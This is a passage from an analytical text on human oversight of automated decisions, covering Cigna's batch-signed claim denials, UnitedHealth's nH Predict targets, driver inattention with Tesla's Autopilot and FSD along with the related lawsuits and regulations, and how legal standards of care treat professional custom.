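In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum used internal documents and interviews with former employees to describe a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna had listed certain tests and procedures, along with the diagnoses for which it considered each one acceptable. Software compared incoming claims with the list and flagged mismatches. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches without seeing the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

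Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work for all the doctors together. One of them rejected 121,000 claims, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. Even that average may overstate the doctors' attention to each claim. By the former employees' account, they opened no files at all, unlike the invented caseworker, who opened each file and spent four seconds on it.

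Cigna's process for these claims gave doctors nothing to read, and the company sent each doctor a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their cases. Habituation doesn't explain the quick denials well, because it gradually weakens a review that was designed to work.

The motive for PxDx was to cut costs. Ordinarily a nurse screens a claim and a medical director reviews it. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial this way could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying a small bill was cheaper. The duty to involve a doctor had therefore protected patients partly by making small denials unprofitable, regardless of how good the doctor's judgment was, and PxDx removed that protection. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It was then paying every claim for the test without review. It estimated that the change would let it deny more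 than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim, and it added the test.

Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that it had created the system to "accelerate payment of claims for certain routine screenings", and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews take place after treatment, so they affect who pays, not whether the patient receives care. The company declined to answer further questions. A former executive, Ron Howrigon, doubted that Cigna had built the system to approve claims, because it had already been paying them.

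Alan Muney, the doctor who led the system's development, defended it by saying that the list identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse, and that reviewing each one by hand would be an "administrative hassle". If the list is accurate, a doctor who reads the file will usually reach the same decision, and members will eventually pay for the review through their premiums. But a list of procedures and diagnoses leaves out whatever is unusual about a patient.

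Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain and took a $350 blood test, which confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor reviewed the case and refused again because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer then found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. Cigna had estimated that only 5 percent of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

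According to a former executive, some colleagues thought the system might fall into a "legal gray zone", but Cigna's lawyers approved it. Insurance executives said that similar systems existed in various forms throughout the industry. Batch signing may therefore have become normal practice, but neither insurers nor their lawyers have the authority to decide whether it satisfies state law. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply.

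### A doctor who pushes the button

Cigna members sued the company in federal court in California in July 2023. Much of the case falls under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits misunderstood how PxDx works. Cigna also argued that the plaintiffs had undermined their own case by alleging that doctors used the system to deny claims, because the plans had promised decisions by doctors.

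The judge rejected this argument in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Courts often defer to a plan administrator's interpretation of the plan, and the judge assumed that Cigna was entitled to the most generous version of that deference. Even so, Cigna could not read the plan as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", because that contradicted the plan's plain language. The plan promised that a doctor would determine whether the care was necessary, and a signature shows only that a doctor authorised the denial.

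The judge took the same view of California's statute, adding that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly "cannot even provide oversight for the algorithm". The statute sets no minimum time. As in the Australian visa cases, speed was used as evidence that someone had not met an existing legal standard.

The ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did, because at that stage a judge must accept the plaintiffs' allegations as true. The judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the treatments. Three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, also lost their claims about the review process. A Cigna medical officer had stated that PxDx did not handle their insurance claims, and they had no evidence to the contrary.

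The other three can still pursue their complaint about the process and seek an order changing how Cigna handles claims, without proving that it owed them money. On this view, a member who was promised a doctor's decision has a grievance if software decided instead, even if a doctor would also have denied the claim.

However, an insurer can remove a contractual promise by rewording next year's policy to say that software may decide. California's statutory physician requirement is harder to avoid. ERISA overrides many state laws affecting employee benefit plans, but not those that regulate insurance, and the judge held that the physician requirement regulates insurance. The judge reasoned in part that it limits the bargains people can make, since Californians can no longer accept review by software in exchange for a lower premium.

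In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs object to denials "without meaningful medical review", a phrase close to the European data-protection test for token human involvement. The case was still pending in late September 2026, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* by Potter (2026), who once worked for Cigna and now criticises the industry.

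### A target tied to the prediction

Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches, which gave them no occasion to disagree with the software. At naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, staff who could disagree with the software may have had a strong reason not to. The company's nH Predict tool compares a patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth has used it for members of Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people. Potter relays a report by the health news site STAT that naviHealth set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the predicted length, and that employees who missed it risked discipline.

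On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 percent is about five hours. The company presumably measured averages across many patients, but that would still leave little room for judgment. An employee who recommended an extra week for one patient would need to cut a week from other patients' stays.

Under such a target, an attentive employee could defer to the prediction as much as a distracted one. A care coordinator might read every clinical note, conclude that a patient needed another week, and still recommend ending coverage on the predicted day because she feared for her job. A better screen or more time per file would not help her. Even a test with planted errors could be falsely reassuring, since she might reject a bad prediction in the test, where nothing depended on it, but follow the same prediction at work. Managers at Polish employment offices who discouraged overrides created a similar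 problem without a numerical target. An inspector who wants to know whether overseers are free to disagree therefore needs to see how their employer rewards and disciplines them.

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The company disputes that it uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions, and called the idea a "faulty premise" when it objected to naming the people who developed the tool. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies nearly all the allegations and adds that the court has not certified the case as a class action. A doctor may well have formally made each decision. But if STAT's report of the target is right, the people making the decisions had to stay within 1 percent of the tool's prediction, so the tool could largely determine the outcome without formally deciding it.

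The best-known number in the case is weaker evidence than the target. The plaintiffs allege that about 90 percent of appeals against these denials succeeded, and some accounts call this a 90 percent error rate. But only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed, or two in every 1,000 denials, so the figure doesn't measure how many of the other 998 were wrong. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the true error rate is probably lower, but the figure can't be used to work out by how much.

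The trial judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrode them, but let two contract claims continue, which depend only on whether UnitedHealthcare kept its promise about who would decide. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a magistrate judge then ordered the company to produce documents going back to November 2017 on how care coordinators and medical directors were evaluated, paid and disciplined. UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict in July 2019, so the plaintiffs should be able to compare staff incentives before and after. The company must also produce its internal AI Review Board's records on the tool, but not the source code or the underlying data.

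That priority seems sensible, because the source code might show why nH Predict suggested 17 days for someone, but not whether a doctor could safely recommend 25. The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and the tool. The increase fits the plaintiffs' account, but it could also have come from a stricter policy or from reviewers catching more unnecessary care.

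The latest reported ruling, on 1 September 2026, did not address who made the decisions. In the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their insurance because nH Predict replaced the review that UnitedHealth had promised. On this theory, members paid for human review, so even those who never had a claim denied were harmed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to respond with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents customers from suing over prices filed with a regulator. It also gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence.

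### What the newer rules require

California strengthened its statute with SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. The act forbids software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity and reserves that decision for a licensed professional. The professional must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. The software may not base its output solely on data about groups of patients.

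SB 1120 requires the professional to review and consider the listed information but does not say how thoroughly. Signing a batch without opening any files would clearly violate that requirement. A doctor who opened each file for ten seconds would be harder to catch, because she could say that she had considered what mattered. The law also does not reach the plans of the many large employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to administer them, because ERISA shields those plans from state insurance law.

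Medicare Advantage plans follow federal rules, which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) revised in 2023 for coverage from January 2024. Before a plan denies care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other appropriate professional with relevant expertise must review the case. The plan must base its decision on the patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. In February 2024, CMS issued guidance saying that plans may use an algorithm to assist them, but a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending a patient's care. Because the rules cover who reviews a case and what they consider, they would prohibit a plan from simply copying nH Predict's estimate into a denial. But a coordinator who reads the notes and then obeys a target could still leave a file that looks compliant.

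Arizona's HB 2175, passed in 2025 and in force since July 2026, sets more detailed rules for how the doctor must work. A medical director must individually review each denial based on medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. Signing denials in batches would breach the duty of individual review, and an insurer would struggle to reconcile a 1 percent target with independent judgment. Maryland's HB 820, also from 2025, largely follows California's law in restricting the software's role and specifying the information it must use.

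Texas's SB 815 (2025) bars the firms and staff who review claims from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part. It leaves courts to decide when a doctor who nearly always follows the system's recommendations has let it make part of the decision. None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review.

### Whether a minimum time would help

A very short review time is good evidence that nobody read the file. No doctor can open and read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, whatever the manual requires. An insurer should be allowed to offer another explanation, but it is fair to expect proof, since the insurer holds the records. As with the hiring manager's rejections, an inspector should look at denials separately from approvals.

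A long review time proves much less than a short one, which is the main problem with setting a legal minimum. If a state had required five minutes for every denial, Cigna's 300,000 denials would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of about 70 full-time doctors over the two months. The insurer would have had to hire more doctors or pay more claims, so the rule would have made mass denial slower and more expensive.

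A minimum review time might not restore the old financial protection. If a doctor costs $200 an hour, five minutes costs about $17, far less than the $135 that Cigna expected to save on each refused nerve test. The review would need to last about 40 minutes to cancel the saving. A minimum that long would waste doctors' time on simple cases, such as a scan that a clinic had clearly repeated by mistake, and leave them less time for difficult ones.

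A minimum review time would not guarantee a better decision either. A doctor could leave the file open without reading it, and an employee facing a target could study a case for an hour and still do what the target required. In van Terheyden's case, the second Cigna doctor appears to have looked at the records but still gave a reason that made little sense.

Regulators could measure the quality of decisions more directly by sending a random sample of denials to outside doctors who do not know what the insurer decided. Unlike the 90 percent figure, the sample would include patients who never appealed. Reviewing 1,000 files for half an hour each would take 500 hours, a fiftieth of the time the five-minute rule would have required at Cigna. Doctors disagree about medical necessity, so a careful regulator would have two of them read each file and treat split opinions separately.

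A low error rate would not excuse batch signing where a contract or statute promises a doctor's decision, just as a glance at a job application is not a human decision even when the software is accurate. But regulators could use the error rate to estimate how much harm the practice was doing, and they could use the insurer's logs to sample more files from the doctors who sign fastest.

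## Driver assistance: instructions to watch the road and what drivers do

A driver supervising a car may have only a few seconds between a hazard coming into view and a collision, whereas an insurer's doctor could spend longer on a file if the company allowed it. Under *partial automation*, which engineers call Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. Tesla sells two such systems. Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to the traffic ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also drives on city streets.

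In the owner's manual for the 2019 Model S, Tesla reserved Autosteer for highways and limited-access roads "with a fully attentive driver", as quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Tesla also told drivers to hold the wheel and be ready to act immediately, and the car displayed a similar message each time they switched Autosteer on. But Tesla did not build the road restriction into the car, so drivers could also use Autopilot on two-lane country roads.

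### What happens to attention in a month

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has run *naturalistic* studies, in which researchers record people's ordinary driving over several weeks. One of them, summarised in its *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, followed people using Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system. After a month, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

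IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab published two further studies in 2024. In the first, 29 volunteers used Pilot Assist in a 2017 Volvo S90 over four weeks. Abhirup Roy of Reuters reported that they were distracted for 30 percent of the time they had the system on. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, they were much more likely to check a phone or eat a sandwich than when driving unassisted. Some did this more often as they grew comfortable with the system, while others were distracted from the beginning.

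Habituation can therefore explain only part of the problem, because people who pick up their phones on the first day haven't had time to get used to the system. The comparison with unassisted driving is also imperfect, because drivers decide when to switch the system on and may choose quiet stretches where they would be tempted to use a phone anyway. The lead researcher, Ian Reagan, told The Washington Times (2024) that he couldn't say whether changes in Volvo's software explained the differences between the three groups of volunteers.

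The second study used a 2020 Tesla Model 3 and 14 people. None of them had driven a Tesla before, according to The Car Guide's *Distracted Drivers Learn to Skirt Limits Set by Partial Automation Systems*. They drove more than 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. On average they responded within about three seconds, which usually kept the warning from escalating.

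Some drivers satisfied the system's attention requirements while doing something else, yet a log of their responses would look like good supervision. IIHS president David Harkey said that drivers learn to do whatever the car trains them to regard as paying attention. The warning has the same weakness as a mandatory "approve" button, because people can respond to either without paying attention. Both samples were small, and neither set of figures shows how many hazards the drivers missed.

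### Inattention as a defect in the car

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating Autopilot after Teslas using it hit emergency vehicles at the roadside. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA set aside 377 of these because another vehicle was at fault, the evidence was unclear, Autopilot was not fully engaged, or Autopilot had nothing to do with the crash. In 211 others, 13 of them fatal, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path.

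For 109 of the frontal crashes, the investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes and at least ten in 19. In 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers either never braked or braked less than a second before impact.

These crashes resemble the errors planted in a capability test, since each driver faced a visible hazard and had a chance to intervene. But the sample leaves out drivers who braked in time, so the figures can't show how often Autopilot users miss a hazard. NHTSA also acknowledged that the true crash rate was uncertain. Tesla's remote data mostly captured crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of the crashes that police record. The agency relied instead on the circumstances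 of individual crashes, particularly whether an attentive driver could have avoided them.

Many of these drivers crashed "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria", so the car had been treating them as engaged. NHTSA concluded that the criteria were too weak and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak driver monitoring with a system that drivers could use in many conditions. If a driver tried to adjust the steering by hand, Autosteer resisted and then switched off, whereas the competing systems the agency tested paused and then resumed. That design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, and the name "Autopilot" could lead them to think they didn't need to.

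In its closing summary, NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Tesla's system and what it could do, which led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". On this reasoning, telling drivers to watch the road does not make misuse solely their fault. A manufacturer has to design for the inattention it can predict, so widespread inattention counts against the manufacturer, as it does under Article 14(2) of the EU's AI Act.

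### The recall and the inquiry into it

In December 2023 Tesla recalled every model with Autopilot. It wrote in its filing that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update with five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes:

- an optional way of switching Autopilot on with a single pull of the lever, meant to stop drivers from cancelling the steering without noticing;
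- stricter attention requirements near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways;
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on;
- a one-week suspension for drivers whose inattention had forced Autopilot off three or five times, depending on whether the car had a usable cabin camera;
- larger and higher warnings on the screen of some models.

The first item was off by default in existing cars, and drivers who turned it on could easily turn it off. The second let drivers use Autopilot on roads that the manual ruled out.

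NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy in April 2024, when it closed the original investigation. It had already found 20 crashes involving cars with the update installed, nine of them frontal. In one test condition, it found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Phil Koopman, who studies the safety of automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried "to do the least possible remedy".

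The twenty crashes don't show whether the update made crashes less frequent. To find out, the agency needed to know how far people had driven with and without the update, so it asked Tesla for weekly mileage. It also asked how Tesla had tested each change on people. More than two and a half years later, the agency does not appear to have published a conclusion. The recall therefore established that predictable inattention can be a defect, but left open how much a carmaker must do about it.

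### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025 a Florida jury considered a case of driver inattention. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Model S on Autopilot along a rural road in Key Largo. He pressed the accelerator, raising the speed to 62 miles per hour, then dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

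McGee accepted that watching for stop signs was his job and that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. At his speed, he would have covered that distance in about 11 seconds. The car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but gave no audible warning and did not apply its emergency brakes. Tesla and the plaintiffs disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled automatic braking.

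The manual and McGee's admissions did not end the case against Tesla, because Tesla also had a record of how he drove. In about three months of ownership he had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shuts the driver out for inattention. On the final trip he had already received one strikeout and five audible warnings. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature. Under the later recall, five or fewer strikeouts would have been enough to suspend him from using it for a week.

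The jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent, according to a Marquette University Law School faculty blog post. Tesla must pay $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages shared between them, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

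Under Florida law, a product can be defective if it is more dangerous than ordinary buyers expect when used as the maker intended or in another way the maker could reasonably foresee. It can also be defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks. Both tests depend on what people are likely to do, not only on the instructions. The plaintiffs proposed three features that the car lacked: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane.

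Tesla argued that McGee caused the crash. It told Reuters that carmakers do not "insure the world against harm" from reckless drivers, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. Some evidence on causation supported Tesla. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot, and that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped him from accelerating. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. But a driver who thinks the car will brake for him has less reason to look up, and McGee testified that he had expected the Tesla to stop for a parked car.

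On appeal, business groups supporting Tesla argue in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that the three features "were not industry custom" in 2019, so ordinary consumers would not have expected them. They also argue that consumers knew a driver had to stay ready to intervene, and that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused false alarms. They warn that companies will withhold safety technology if including one feature makes them liable for leaving out others.

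The argument about custom is weaker than the one about causation. Under the Florida statute that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites, the standard for a design is the "state of the art of scientific and technical knowledge" when the product was made. As under the AI Act, that can be ahead of common practice. General Motors had sold Super Cruise since 2017, with a camera to monitor the driver and software that confined the system to mapped highways. So two of the three features were feasible, although that doesn't prove they would have saved Benavides Leon. Custom still affects what consumers expect, and so does advertising. Tesla had released a video with a caption saying that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", but no evidence showed that McGee had seen it.

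In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, holding that the evidence "more than supported" it (Carrier Management, 2026). The case is now before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked it to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, according to iFeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). That would reduce them to about $128 million. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems stalled in March, according to the same report. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and no decision appears to have come by early December.

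Even if the verdict survives, it won't set a level of driver attention that every carmaker must ensure. The jury decided that one design was defective and was partly to blame for one crash. Carmakers will presumably notice the amount awarded, but another jury could weigh similar facts differently.

### Permission to text

While the verdict was under challenge, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was encouraging drivers to pay less attention. In November 2025 he told shareholders that Tesla would soon let people text while using FSD, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Allows Texting While Using FSD In Certain Situations* (2025). On 4 December a user of X wrote that they had been on their phone "for an extended period of time" with the latest version, and asked whether they could text and drive. Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes".

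The driver already had the habit when Musk, the head of the company, approved it. But Musk cannot change traffic law, and texting at the wheel is illegal in nearly every state (Fortune, 2025). Supercar Blondie's *Elon Musk said Tesla FSD will let drivers use their phones* reports that police in Illinois, Arizona and New York told Business Insider they make no exception for FSD. Tesla did not offer to accept liability either. A driver who relied on Musk's reply could be fined for texting and blamed for a crash, while the company continued to describe the system as supervised. Anthropic could change how often its coding agent asked for approval without anyone else's consent, but Tesla can change only what its cars allow, not what the law requires of drivers.

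Regulators had objected to Tesla's messages before. Teslarati's *Tesla social media posts 'conflict' with capabilities* reports an email in which an NHTSA official wrote that the company's accounts had endorsed posts showing "disengaged driver behavior". CBT News' *U.S. officials have questions as Tesla allows longer hands-free driving with Autopilot* reports that an earlier decision to let some drivers use Autopilot for longer without their hands on the wheel had also alarmed US safety officials. In another letter, NHTSA objected to a function that suggested FSD to drowsy drivers, who are least able to supervise it.

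NHTSA's current FSD investigation concerns crashes in fog, glare and dust, where the software may fail to detect that its cameras can't see well enough. It covers 3.2 million vehicles and in March 2026 reached a stage that typically precedes a recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). In a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla whether each of 15 public statements was accurate and whether it implied more automation than the system has. The statements include Musk's reply about texting and his endorsement of a video in which a driver makes espresso, leans back out of reach of the wheel and talks of taking a nap.

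The letter also requires Tesla to list all "acceptable activities" for drivers using FSD, assess how each affects their ability to intervene, and provide its data on reaction times. If Tesla lists texting, it will need evidence that a person reading a message can look up, understand the road and act in time. Leaving texting out would contradict its chief executive. Tesla must also say which forms of misuse it considered when developing the system and what it did about each, and after Musk's reply it would struggle to describe texting as unforeseeable.

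Tesla got more time to answer eight of the questions, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) kept the 12 August deadline for the answers on public statements and acceptable activities. Neither answer appears to be public. In September, a House Democrat urged the agency to act on misuse of both systems, including by drivers who fall asleep, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

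Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported further deaths in November from partly redacted federal records. An engaged system did not necessarily cause the crash, and the redactions make it harder for outsiders to find out what the driver was doing. By early December, Tesla's chief executive had approved of texting while driving, which remained illegal in most of the country, and NHTSA had not announced what it would require Tesla to do about it.

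### Two rules made in advance

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates when it suspects a defect, so it examined Autopilot after people had died. Countries that apply UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, check partial automation before it goes on sale. The regulation leaves the driver responsible but requires the system to monitor whether the driver is engaged, including where they are looking, and to escalate its warnings if they aren't. If the driver still does not respond, the system must try to bring the car to a safe stop. After repeated or prolonged inattention, it must prevent the driver from using it for the rest of the trip.

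Manufacturers must not describe the system in ways that mislead customers about what it can do, and they must report on its safety once it is in use. A reply like Musk's would therefore raise a question under the approval rules as well as traffic law.

Regulation 171 addresses what drivers actually do by requiring the car to monitor the driver continuously. This is more demanding than an instruction in a manual, but a camera can only detect where someone is looking. A driver can face the road without realizing that the car will not brake for a stopped truck, much as Skitka's students followed a mistaken aid with accurate instruments in front of them. An approval authority can test whether the monitoring detects a driver who looks away, but that test does not show whether drivers who look ahead intervene in time. Reports from cars in use may eventually provide some of that evidence.

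The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out when a person may lawfully stop watching the road. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene. A car that depends on the driver's supervision cannot qualify, even if it usually drives well and many owners have stopped supervising it. Until a vehicle is authorised, the person at the wheel remains the driver and is responsible for how it is driven.

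Authorisation moves that responsibility. While an authorised feature is driving, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge", who is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. A company that has accepted the role of "authorised self-driving entity" answers to the regulator instead. The user still has duties such as insuring the vehicle. Tesla, by contrast, offered its customers permission to text but did not take responsibility for what the car did while they texted.

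The act also requires the government's safety principles to aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That standard does not get easier to meet as people grow careless, unlike Anthropic's comparison with the average user clicking through prompts. The act makes it an offence to market an unauthorised vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether they need to watch the road. In June 2025 the government said it planned to bring the whole act into force in the second half of 2027.

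A user-in-charge may still have to take over when the car signals them to. They must stay fit to drive, and they lose their immunity if they fail to take control by the end of a warning period. They no longer have to notice every hazard, but someone who has been reading for an hour must still understand the traffic around them before that period ends. Before authorising the car, regulators can test how long people need to do this.

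## Medicine: when a profession's custom sets the legal standard

The business groups supporting Tesla argue that the safety features its car lacked were not yet customary in the industry. American courts usually treat industry custom as relevant but not decisive. For most of the twentieth century, they made an exception for doctors and judged them by what other doctors customarily did. Medicine is therefore a likely place for a habit of relying on AI to become the legal standard, if that can happen anywhere.

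### Tugs without radios

People are negligent if their failure to take reasonable care harms someone. *The T.J. Hooper*, decided by a federal appeals court in New York in 1932, is the classic American case on whether common practice determines what care is reasonable. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper, 60 F.2d 737 (2d Cir. 1932)* reproduces Judge Learned Hand's opinion.

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were each towing three coal barges up the coast towards New York. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale rose the next day, and off New Jersey each tug lost the last barge in its tow.

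The weather bureau broadcast forecasts at ten each morning and evening. Four other tows had sheltered at the breakwater that afternoon, influenced by the morning forecast or a similar report. The evening forecast was worse, predicting "fresh to strong" winds. The masters of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* heard neither forecast, because the only radio receivers on board were their personal sets, which did not work. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter if he had received such a report.

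Only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with radio receivers, while the others left that to their crews. Judge Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway. A receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and a tug pulling half a mile of heavy barges had little ability to manoeuvre once a storm began. Common practice usually shows what is prudent, he wrote, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and the courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

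Hand could reach this result without rejecting a settled custom because some tugs had working radios and others did not. A defendant whose whole trade does the same thing could argue that Hand's best-known sentences went further than the case required. Hand also relied on practice, treating the tug masters who took shelter as impartial experts who had confirmed their opinion by their own conduct. The conduct of a careful minority can therefore be evidence against the majority.

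The barges' owner also lost, partly because its examinations of the pumps had been "perfunctory" and Hand did not accept them as proper care.

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A person should take a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the burden of taking it, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Juries seldom do the calculation, but the formula helps show which facts matter.

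### Why courts deferred to doctors

Under the older American rule, courts judged doctors by whether they had used methods "generally recognized and accepted" in their branch of the profession as "customary and proper" (quoted in Healthcare Perspectives Blog, *A new standard of care for medical liability*, 2025). Jurors can more easily understand why a tug needs a radio than judge a course of chemotherapy. Courts also assumed that doctors' customs grew out of training and concern for patients, whereas a tug owner might leave out a radio to save money. That assumption is weaker when a hospital buys an AI system to save its doctors' time.

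English law went further in doctors' favour. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient suffered hip fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctor gave without a muscle relaxant and with little physical restraint. Doctors disagreed about whether to use either. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. Under this test, the support of a respectable minority of doctors is enough. The jury found for the hospital.

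*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added a check by allowing judges to reject expert opinion that has no logical basis. A two-year-old boy suffered severe brain damage after a doctor failed to come when a nurse called about his breathing. The hospital argued that the doctor would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come, and expert witnesses disagreed about whether that would have been acceptable. The House of Lords held that an opinion has a logical basis only if the experts have weighed the risks and benefits. The Lords expected judges to reject expert opinion only rarely, and the hospital won.

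The Supreme Court of Washington State had already gone much further in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, because it affected only about one in 25,000 people that age. Barbara Helling had lost much of her sight to it by age 32. The court held her doctors negligent as a matter of law, because the test was simple, inexpensive and harmless.

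The decision is hard to defend on medical grounds. If the test gave a false alarm for even 1 percent of healthy people, doctors would send about 250 of them for further examination for every case they found. The judges saw one injured patient but none of the healthy people who would have been sent for needless examinations. Washington's legislature passed a statute in 1975 intended to restore the professional standard, and few courts elsewhere followed *Helling*.

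In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, approved its first restatement of the law of medical malpractice. It defines reasonable care as "the care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers". According to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, custom informs this standard but does not determine it. Aaron, Robertson and colleagues (2025) explain in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* that juries can sometimes override customary practices that fall short of contemporary standards. The restatement also gives weight to evidence-based guidelines, which vary in quality.

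A restatement binds a state's courts only if they adopt it. But many courts had been moving this way for decades, and a 2000 law review article was titled *The quiet demise of deference to custom*.

### A tumour in a scan marked clear

Suppose that 100 radiologists in a region use an AI system that marks chest scans as "suspicious" or "clear". Their hospitals' manuals still require them to read every scan, but most now sign the clear ones without opening them. One of these scans shows a small tumour that a radiologist who looked would probably have seen. The patient finds out a year later, when the cancer is harder to treat, and sues.

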